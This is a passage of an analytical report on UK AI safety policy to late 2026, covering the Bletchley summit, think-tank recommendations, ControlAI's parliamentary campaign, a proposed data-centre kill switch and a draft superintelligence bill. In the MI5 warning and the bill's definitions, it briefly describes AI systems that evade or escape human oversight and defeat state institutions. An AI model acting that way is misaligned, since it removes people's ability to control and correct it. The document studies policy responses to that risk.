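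The worry about companies gained support in 2026, when Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. Anthropic had also taken on Sunak. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling argues for a compulsory gap before policymakers can join companies they dealt with in government. Clifford said he was joining because Anthropic took seriously people's wish for control over how AI is used. His new job does not show that he favoured anyone in 2023, but an adviser who might one day want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

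### The civil society statement at the summit

Some of the invited organisations objected to the summit's priorities during the summit. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, published their joint statement, which seven organisations and five individual experts signed. The Ada Lovelace Institute signed it, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, even though the Centre's main subject is extreme risk.

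The signatories said that AI was already affecting people's pay, benefits, medical care and treatment at borders. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones, with independent tests at every stage of an AI system's development and use. They also asked for research free of industry influence and assessments of AI where people use it as well as in laboratories. They objected most strongly to governments treating "a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts", which they said would concentrate power further.

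Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who signed, told Scientific American that the process should not be "an opportunity for capture by companies". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another signatory, worried that work on theoretical future risks would divert effort from laws against present ones. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who was not at the summit, thought even a broader list of risks would help companies too much, and wanted regulation to start from people's rights.

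There was a case for the narrow agenda, but it does not explain why so few people from outside the industry were invited. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from an American think tank, notes that the government had defined the scope precisely, and judges the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance. The United States and China might not have agreed to a declaration that also covered policing, borders and workers' rights. The government could still have invited more outsiders to discuss the same topic. The signatories pointed out that only a small part of civil society had been there. Others had to make do with the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit.

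The statement had little visible effect on the new institute's remit. AISI concentrated on the most advanced models, and its tests remained voluntary. AISI did include some work on social effects, but the Taskforce had recruited the Collective Intelligence Project for that two months before the statement, so the work cannot be attributed to the signatories.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations

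In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute responded to the government's white paper on AI regulation with 18 recommendations, which drew partly on its polling of the public. The white paper relied on existing regulators, although none of them had full responsibility for AI in areas such as recruitment. Governments adopted some of the easier recommendations, at least in part, but did not act on most of those that needed a new law.

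| What the institute asked for in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More money for regulators | The government announced some in February 2024 |
| Compulsory reporting by developers of the largest models | Companies made voluntary agreements on testing and safety |
| A legal duty on regulators to follow the white paper's principles | No such law |
| A possible AI ombudsman to help people who have suffered harm | No ombudsman |
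| A broad definition of AI safety at the summit | The summit concentrated on frontier models |

The extra money is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because a plan that relied on existing regulators would have needed to fund them better whatever the institute said. The voluntary agreements followed from Sunak's talks with the companies and lacked the legal force that the institute considered essential.

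Labour's promise of binding regulation came closer to what the institute wanted, though it was narrower. Labour also had political reasons to make it. Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, had attacked Sunak after Bletchley for warning of grave dangers and then declining to legislate. The institute's detailed proposals may have made the promise easier to defend, but Labour would probably have made it anyway.

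In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached conclusions much like the institute's. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says that the law is "patchy and confused", that no single body co-ordinates regulation, and that some people will be unable to get redress. The committee also criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and asked the government to act immediately. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained about the delay.

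Ministers' statements have been inconsistent. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He reasoned that the country lacked the data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train the necessary models, so he saw no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owner, but that does not amount to a ban.

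Days later, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the comparison to argue for expert institutions such as AISI. It also supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's case, because AISI has the experts but no law to enforce.

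In the same speech Narayan mentioned his ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Such images are the kind of everyday harm the institute wants governments to take seriously. But Labour had promised in its manifesto to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, and voters could easily understand the harm. Three prime ministers have so far done very little about the institute's central demand, a general system of enforceable rules.

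### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and incident reporting

In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the government to set up a system for recording AI incidents, meaning occasions when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. People in aviation and medicine have long learned from such records. Each regulator hears mainly about AI incidents in its own field, and a fault in a general-purpose model may fall outside every regulator's remit.

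The centre suggested that the government start with AI in its own public services. It also proposed that officials look for gaps in what regulators record, and that the science department build the capacity to monitor incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. The proposal came out days before a general election, so the ministers who would have to act on it were not yet in office. Burnham's government has since abolished the science department.

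By the end of 2026 the prime minister supported the general idea. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham calls for international agreement on four "guardrails". One would have developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Another would have independent experts check how developers manage those risks, as the signatories at Bletchley had also wanted. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting.

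These are aims for a negotiation. The only reporting duty in Burnham's announcement comes from a separate measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. That might cover an AI system's attack on a hospital's computers, but not dangerous advice that an AI system gave to patients.

Burnham's change of mind also has a more obvious explanation than a think-tank report from 2024. When he took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Then came a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said appeared to have involved AI tools. AISI also sent him a letter, dated 29 November, about the growing risks, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.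 Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

AISI's letter suggests that non-profits also influenced government more slowly, through the institute itself. Non-profit researchers helped to staff AISI and design its early tests in 2023, and three years later its officials could write directly to the prime minister. This help may have mattered more than any single report, though by then AISI had its own evidence and staff.

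Burnham would probably have included incident reporting in his list of guardrails without the centre's work. The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed theirs throughout the summer. The centre may well have made the idea familiar to officials. Its more distinctive proposal, a record of failures in the government's own AI systems, is not on the list. If the government adopted that proposal, there would be a stronger case that the centre was responsible.

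## The campaign in Parliament for binding rules on advanced AI

ControlAI has mostly approached parliamentarians, who seldom write policy but can question ministers, lead debates, table amendments and introduce bills. This work is easier for the public to trace than private meetings with officials, because Hansard, the official record of Parliament, contains every speech. Several members have thanked ControlAI by name in their speeches.

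### From a cold contact to a bill

ControlAI's staff first approach a parliamentarian who does not know them and offer a briefing on extinction risk. They then ask the parliamentarian to sign a short statement, and ControlAI publishes the signatories' names and photographs on its website. The last step is action in Parliament, with ControlAI advising on legislation, amendments and debates. By the spring of 2026, it had a complete bill ready for any member willing to introduce one.

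ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the campaign itself. Its signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for a global effort against extinction risk. They distinguish specialised AI, which helps science and growth, from superintelligent AI, which would endanger national security. But they ask only that the UK keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. The statement doesn't call for a ban, so someone who thought a ban foolish could honestly sign it.

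More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. In May 2026 the published list had 120 different names: 44 MPs (about 7% of the House of Commons), 44 peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and nationalist politicians, and a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. The members of the devolved legislatures have no vote at Westminster, where an AI law would have to pass.

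### The Lords debates of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate in the House of Lords on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. He began with a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human control. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard. He then urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement against it. These demands go well beyond the statement and match ControlAI's aims.

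Seven of the first nine speakers appear on ControlAI's list of May 2026, but they did not all repeat its argument. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers such as Palantir, which had just won a £240 million defence contract. Baroness Foster brought up unregulated AI toys and the harm chatbots can do to young people. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, so ControlAI was not the only organisation supplying material. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party, who is not on the list, thought human-level AI was heavily hyped and spoke instead about how badly a society that relies on AI would cope with a power cut.

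Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, opened a second debate on 29 January. He asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and he too thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament (2026)). He cited the Warnock committee on fertility treatment to show that rules can come before a technology. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit settled public worries early, which Hunt thought had helped British research.

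Members of the House of Lords disagreed about a moratorium. The Bishop of Hereford thought it was the only safe way forward. Baroness Neville-Jones called it highly desirable but did not think it possible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI or help others to do so while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, believed that nobody could enforce one. He wanted the government to consult on giving AISI a legal right to test models. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, hoped the minister would confirm that there was no plan to suppress superintelligence.

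The minister, Baroness Lloyd, rejected the moratorium, arguing that the best protection against future harm was for Britain to become a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). Five days later another minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

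The transcripts show that ControlAI helped both peers who opened these debates. They are weaker evidence that the debates would not have happened without that help. Fairfax told the Lords that he had first spoken there about the subject in his twenties and had returned to it two years earlier, before ControlAI began its briefings. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who is not on ControlAI's list, had also opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

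### The kill switch amendment

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of ControlAI's supporters, proposed new clause 12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would have given ministers a last-resort power to order UK data centres to shut down during an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the organisation worked on the proposal with Sobel and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Amending a government bill has a practical advantage over introducing a new one, because ministers have already found parliamentary time for the government bill.

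NC12 also defined superintelligence, and ControlAI hoped this would become the first such definition in any law. It covered AI systems that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". In a later article for PoliticsHome, Sobel encouraged the Lords to take up the idea in the autumn. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who is also on ControlAI's list, then proposed a "kill switch" amendment in the Lords.

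The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argued that such a power could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. A British minister could turn off a data centre in Slough, for instance, but not one in Texas running the same model. Sobel himself accepted that the power had limits and went on to propose something much more ambitious.

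### What the superintelligence bill would do

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In his speech, Sobel called superintelligent AI "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports.

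ControlAI published an advance draft of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has 42 sections. Press quotations from the September version differ from this draft by at least one word, so some details may have changed. The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

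Building a system before finding out whether it could defeat the army would be reckless, so the draft also controls "precursors", things that bring such a system closer.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Let ministers make suppliers record who uses it and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human control | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills |
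| Accelerants | AI systems that do much of AI research by themselves | Forbid work on them |

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company that did this work intentionally could not defend itself by showing that it meant to benefit people or had followed a voluntary safety code. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting its staff watch. If a model's precursor capabilities came close to threatening national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

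The government would also have to seek a worldwide treaty, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year, and rehearse its emergency plans every six months.

ControlAI's bill might affect a good deal of ordinary AI development, although ControlAI calls it "surgical". A model that gets better at programming usually also gets better at hacking, and the draft would require developers to manage abilities that carry over in this way. A company in London might then find it hard to train a much better coding assistant. The Home Secretary would have to keep the burden proportionate to the risk and would set most of the details later through regulations, so it isn't clear from the text alone how strict the law would be. The draft also needs correcting, because the section that sets the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

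### The refusal, the letter and the missing second reading

Ministers refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they did not think a ban was the "right approach", but said they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. They did not dispute that the technology was moving fast. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to MPs from the previous day, said that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

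On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government did not change its position.

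Three days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report asking for an AI bill. Sobel chairs the committee, but its recommendations are quite different from ControlAI's. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports that the committee wanted stricter duties for riskier systems, compulsory transparency, a ban on some uses of AI that violate human rights, and an independent body with strong powers over AI providers. These proposals mostly concern everyday harms. The report is evidence of wider support in Parliament for binding regulation, but not of support for ControlAI's ban.

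Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. No record of what happened that day has been found. The Commons deals with private members' bills on certain Fridays and usually reaches only the first few on the list. One objection is enough to stop a bill that MPs have not had time to debate. Cambrian News' *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) described a debate on 19 November, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs probably did not have time to debate Sobel's bill six days earlier.

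Lake, another ControlAI supporter, asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership at the G20. Backbench debates like this one do not change the law, but a minister has to attend and respond.

### Objections to the campaign and the replies

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. In the January debates, one peer defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every domain. Lord Tarassenko preferred a scale from Google DeepMind, on which AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already counts as superhuman within its narrow field. AlphaFold would be legal under ControlAI's draft because it cannot defeat the police. But a hacking system that could disable a large government department would arguably meet the draft's definition, even if it were very poor at everything else.

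The draft defines superintelligence by its effects, so a court would not have to decide what intelligence is. This also fits the campaign's argument, which is about losing control of a system rather than how intelligent it is. The drawback is that the definition depends on what a system could do in a conflict, and nobody wants to stage one to test this. In practice, prosecutors would rely heavily on the precursor rules, which are more specific but also more likely to affect useful products.

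Some opponents doubt that superintelligence is near enough to need a law. Tarassenko noted that a minority of experts, including Yann LeCun, think it is a long way off and do not expect it to come from language models. Hunt uses the Warnock example to reply that the best time to make a rule is before anyone can break it. This argument is persuasive for the ban on superintelligence itself, which would do little harm if such systems proved impossible, but less so for the restrictions on precursors, which companies would have to follow straight away.

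The more serious practical objection is that Britain can't stop the work in other countries. The draft would not criminalise work done wholly abroad. The ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the company could move the research overseas. Britain might then lose both the industry and its influence over it. Baroness Lloyd's argument for leading in AI rests on a similar worry.

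ControlAI presents the British ban as a first step towards a treaty. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, responds to the question about China by saying that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a national ban has to come with an effort to prevent and deter its development elsewhere. He says ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices in Washington. Hunt reminded the Lords that governments agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and that over 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

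These replies show that a treaty is possible in principle, but they do little to answer Neville-Jones's objection about the Trump administration, and Hassabis's offer depends on an agreement that does not yet exist. Inspectors also already know how to recognise chemical weapons, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would have to cover research whose results nobody has seen, done on computers that companies also use for ordinary work. ControlAI's draft includes plans for verification and inspection, but other governments would have to accept them.

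Miotti also rejects the proposal by several company heads merely to slow AI development. He argues that if superintelligence would kill everyone, reaching it more slowly does not help. This assumes that researchers would not learn how to control such a system in the extra time. In January Lord Goldsmith, one of the campaign's supporters, described the aim more cautiously, as a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled", which would make a ban fairly similar to a long slowdown.

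On economic growth, ControlAI's supporters say the rules would leave most AI alone. Hunt argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain can let useful applications flourish while regulating only the most powerful models. But many useful applications run on those models, so a rule that holds back the models also holds back the applications.

Another criticism is that the campaign's count of signatories could mislead. Parliamentarians risk little by signing ControlAI's statement, since a Labour MP who signs is only asking the party to keep its word and an opposition MP gets an easy way to embarrass the government. ControlAI nevertheless describes the signatories as supporters of its campaign on preventing extinction risk, so a casual reader could easily conclude that more than 100 parliamentarians want a ban.

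The September letter is a better answer to this than anything ControlAI has said about the statement, because its signatories did ask for a ban, after the government had refused one. The May list contained 88 MPs and peers, so the number of names fell less than one might expect when the request became much stronger. At least one signatory of the letter, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, was not on the earlier list. But peers do not face re-election, and former ministers have less to fear from annoying a prime minister, so a vote on the bill would have been a much better test of how many MPs were ready to defy the government.

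### Whether government policy changed

ControlAI has access to Parliament. It has briefed many parliamentarians, supported speakers in debates, and written a bill that an MP introduced. Before its campaign, few British politicians had asked for a law against superintelligence, and no bill to prohibit it existed. ControlAI can fairly claim much of the credit for putting that proposal before Parliament.

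The government's position on regulation moved much less. In November 2025 it told the Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, that the possibility must be taken seriously, and that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Ten months later, after several debates and one bill, Goldsmith asked what Britain was discussing with other governments about the danger. In its reply of 28 September 2026, the government mentioned "serious risks" and co-operation between safety institutes, and repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

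Ministers' language changed more noticeably at the end of November, when Burnham told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027 and will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). A few days later Narayan, the AI minister, said in a radio interview that he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction (LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

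The government has moved at best part of the way towards Fairfax's three demands. Narayan came close to the first, but he was answering an interviewer's question, not announcing a policy. The government has refused the second, a ban in the UK. On the third, Burnham is seeking an international agreement through the G20, as the letter had asked, but he wants it to cover human control, openness and independent checks, not a prohibition on superintelligence.

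The G20 presidency was an obvious opportunity for any prime minister who wanted such an agreement, and the cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter are more likely than ControlAI's campaign to have changed Burnham's mind. ControlAI may have made it easier for him to find support in Parliament once he had decided to act. It had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but it reported this by mid-2026, so it probably met Keir Starmer's staff rather than Burnham's.

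## Evaluations of how effective the organisations are

The parliamentary record shows what ControlAI's supporters said and did, but not whether the campaign did well compared with others or whether its donors could have spent their money better. Several people have tried to answer such questions, but most worked for, funded or collaborated with the organisation they were assessing.

What counts as success depends on an organisation's strategy. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes two. An organisation can try to make politicians or voters care more about AI safety, or it can take their present interest as fixed and look for proposals that also serve goals they already have. ControlAI mostly does the first, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience seems closer to the second. Judging both by signatures gathered would therefore badly underrate the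 centre, and judging them by recommendations adopted would underrate ControlAI almost as much.

### Impact reports

*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), written by ControlAI's founder, gives the organisation's results for December 2024 to January 2026. More than 110 UK parliamentarians backed its campaign, including about half of those its staff had briefed. Journalists published 18 pieces as a result of its work, and 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. The founder concludes that ControlAI has "proven" that taking extinction risk directly to democratic institutions works.

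Most of these figures measure activity, and some are hard to interpret. The message total combines two countries, so it doesn't show how many messages reached anyone in Westminster. Torchbearer Community, a group that builds tools for contacting politicians, reports 140,000 messages sent "along with ControlAI". Many messages probably appear in both organisations' totals, so adding the totals together could count them twice.

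Claims about what the organisations caused go further than the evidence. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the organisation's work "sparked" the two House of Lords debates of January 2026. Hansard supports only the weaker claim that ControlAI helped the peers who opened them.

Research organisations make similar claims in drier language. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, GovAI published more research that year than ever before and was "directly informing policymaking processes" in the UK, Europe and the United States. Readers can check the first claim by counting papers, but the claim about policymaking is as hard to check as CSER's claim to have changed international norms.

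The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's list of activities for 2024 is more specific. The centre sent the Commons Public Accounts Committee written evidence on the government's own use of AI, and advised officials in the science department on regulating frontier AI. Without the list, outsiders might never learn of this advice. But the list records only what the centre did, and officials may ignore the advice they receive. Organisations also write such reports partly for donors, and few would report that a year of briefings had changed nothing.

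### Funders and charity recommenders

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give money away, recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to its members in 2023. Founders Pledge spends around 20 days researching each organisation it recommends, according to its *Our approach to charity*, and looks at factors including the track record, the team and the evidence of cost-effectiveness. It has a different process for "hits-based" work, where a funder accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. Policy advice usually belongs in that category.

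Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* credits the centre with contributing to three policy changes. The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy described AI as a potential extreme risk and adopted many of the centre's recommendations. The government drew on the centre's expertise and contacts for its 2023 biological security strategy. Officials also extended the period covered by the National Security Risk Assessment from two years to five.

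Of these, only the defence strategy is specifically about AI. The longer time horizon would be the easiest to investigate, because it is a single number that somebody must have proposed changing. An evaluator could find out who first proposed five years and what officials had planned before that. Founders Pledge says only that the centre "contributed", which could mean anything from writing the proposal to agreeing with one that officials already liked.

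Founders Pledge also bases part of its recommendation on the argument that British policy matters because other countries may copy it and because the leading AI companies have offices in London. This argument has little to do with the centre's own record, and would equally support funding GovAI or any other competent policy organisation in Britain.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave a much larger endorsement. *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records its grant of £4 million over three years and its promise to match up to £3 million from other donors. If the centre raised the full £3 million, it would receive £10 million in all. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the centre.

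Grants on this scale show that people with a strong interest in spending the money well expected good results. They may have had better evidence than they published, since a funder can ask for confidential drafts or phone an official for a reference. But the decisions of several funders are not independent, because a matching offer gives others a reason to donate, and a funder may check an organisation less carefully after hearing that a respected colleague has approved it.

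### ControlAI compared with eight other campaigns

The most detailed evaluation is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza (an online name) and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded the group and are members. The two writers let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose all this at the start and invite criticism. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff.

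By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after starting with no parliamentary contacts, ControlAI reported that 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The list published that month had only 120 different names. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

The signatures came from more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. This rate is impressive, but it does not mean that half of Parliament would sign if briefed. ControlAI approached all parliamentarians, and those with no interest in AI would probably have ignored the invitation.

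The rate also doesn't account for all the signatures. If ControlAI had held 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had yet to sign, 48.5% would be about 78 people, leaving nearly 50 others, although the exact number is uncertain. The rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began, and some of these people may have needed little persuading. The authors estimate that emails from the public accounted for only 5 to 10 signatures. British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, so each of these signatures took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

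The evaluation compared these results with those of eight campaigns. The annual rates below are calculated from its figures, and the last column divides each rate by the number of staff who worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Who signed or joined | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
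| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | About 50, mostly Conservative MPs | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
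| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Unknown | Not comparable |

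On these figures, ControlAI recruited quickly and with few people. The paper calls it "among the most staff-efficient" campaigns, which is suitably cautious because Zero Hour's range runs from well below ControlAI's 31 to well above it, depending on whether one or two people did the work.

The ranking changes again if ControlAI's count includes only Westminster signatories, as the counts for Zero Hour and the People's Pledge do. ControlAI has 93 of these, which is 70 a year, or about 23 a year for each member of staff. That is near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. The comparison is slightly unfair to ControlAI because its staff also spent time on the devolved legislatures.

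ControlAI does even worse when only MPs are counted, and it is MPs who decide whether a government bill survives. The 44 MPs on its May list are an average of 33 a year. Zero Hour gained 35 MPs a year, apparently with fewer parliamentary staff, and the People's Pledge gained 87. Peers made up about half of ControlAI's Westminster total but only a fifth of Zero Hour's, though the January debates showed that they are still worth recruiting.

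The comparison with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign has a similar problem. The campaign reportedly signed up 6.8% of all councillors, and ControlAI 8.9% of all parliamentarians. But 125 people are 8.9% of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. If that total was used, the numerator should also leave out members of the devolved legislatures, which reduces it to 93 and the share to 6.6%.

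### Whether the comparison is fair

The campaigns chosen for comparison differed in method, size and political setting, but all were well known and fairly successful, which makes them a demanding standard for a small, new organisation. Only Zero Hour, the People's Pledge and the Big Ask are reasonably close comparisons. Greenpeace was recruiting voters, and Results UK counts people who join groups of parliamentarians interested in its subject, which requires almost nothing of them.

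Dividing a campaign's total by its length also favours young campaigns, because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign first. It would be better to compare ControlAI's first sixteen months with Zero Hour's first sixteen months than with Zero Hour's average over five and a half years. The annual figure for Results UK means very little, since many people must have joined and left over four decades.

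According to the paper, ControlAI had none of the advantages that helped the others, such as founders with parliamentary connections, famous supporters or an established organisation behind it. Its subject was also much newer. The paper identifies only one sitting legislator anywhere who had previously signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu.

These are good reasons to be impressed, but ControlAI had other advantages. Labour had promised binding regulation a few months before the campaign began, and the heads of the leading AI companies had already signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI's text relies on both. The paper nevertheless rates signing that text as a "high" commitment, the same as backing Zero Hour's bill, which the government had not adopted.

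### From a signature to a law

The Big Ask campaign is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. Friends of the Earth began the campaign in May 2005, after voluntary targets for cutting emissions had, in its view, failed. It asked for legally binding annual targets. The Labour government had announced a climate change bill by October 2006 (Carter and Childs, 2016, *The Big Ask*), and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008.

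The ControlAI comparison notes that the Big Ask campaign took 18 months to get a bill into the Queen's Speech, while ControlAI took 16 months to get 125 signatures. But a government bill is a far greater achievement than a list of signatures. By June 2026, 18 months after ControlAI started, ministers had no comparable bill, and three months later they refused to support Sobel's.

*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* (Carter and Childs, 2018) explains the success with the multiple streams framework, a political science theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, usually briefly. Climate politics offered such an opening in 2006, and Friends of the Earth used it first to win support from all parties and then to strengthen the bill. Childs worked for Friends of the Earth, so this is partly an insider's account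 too, but it does try to explain how a campaign led to a law.

If Carter and Childs are right, signatures mainly help campaigners prepare for an opportunity they cannot create alone. The Big Ask also had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Zero Hour has collected nearly twice as many parliamentarians' names as ControlAI and is still campaigning for its bill.

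A list of parliamentary supporters can also shrink after an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's list should be less vulnerable because its supporters come from several parties and include peers, who do not stand in general elections.

The effect of the People's Pledge is harder to judge. Britain did hold a referendum on the European Union, but YouGov had found 61% support for one before the campaign began, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for one in October 2011. With so much support, the referendum might well have happened without the Pledge.

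The ControlAI comparison acknowledges that collecting signatures is not the same as changing policy, and that some parliamentarians might have come to the same view through the news. It still argues that ControlAI was clearly the major reason parliamentarians spoke out, because parliamentarians have acknowledged the danger so strongly only in the UK. But the UK had also hosted the Bletchley summit and created the first government testing institute, so British politicians had other reasons to be ahead of those in other countries.

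The evaluation also recommends giving ControlAI more money as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. This doesn't follow from its evidence, because it compares staff numbers rather than budgets and doesn't estimate how much a signature reduces any risk.

### Ministers' meetings with the industry

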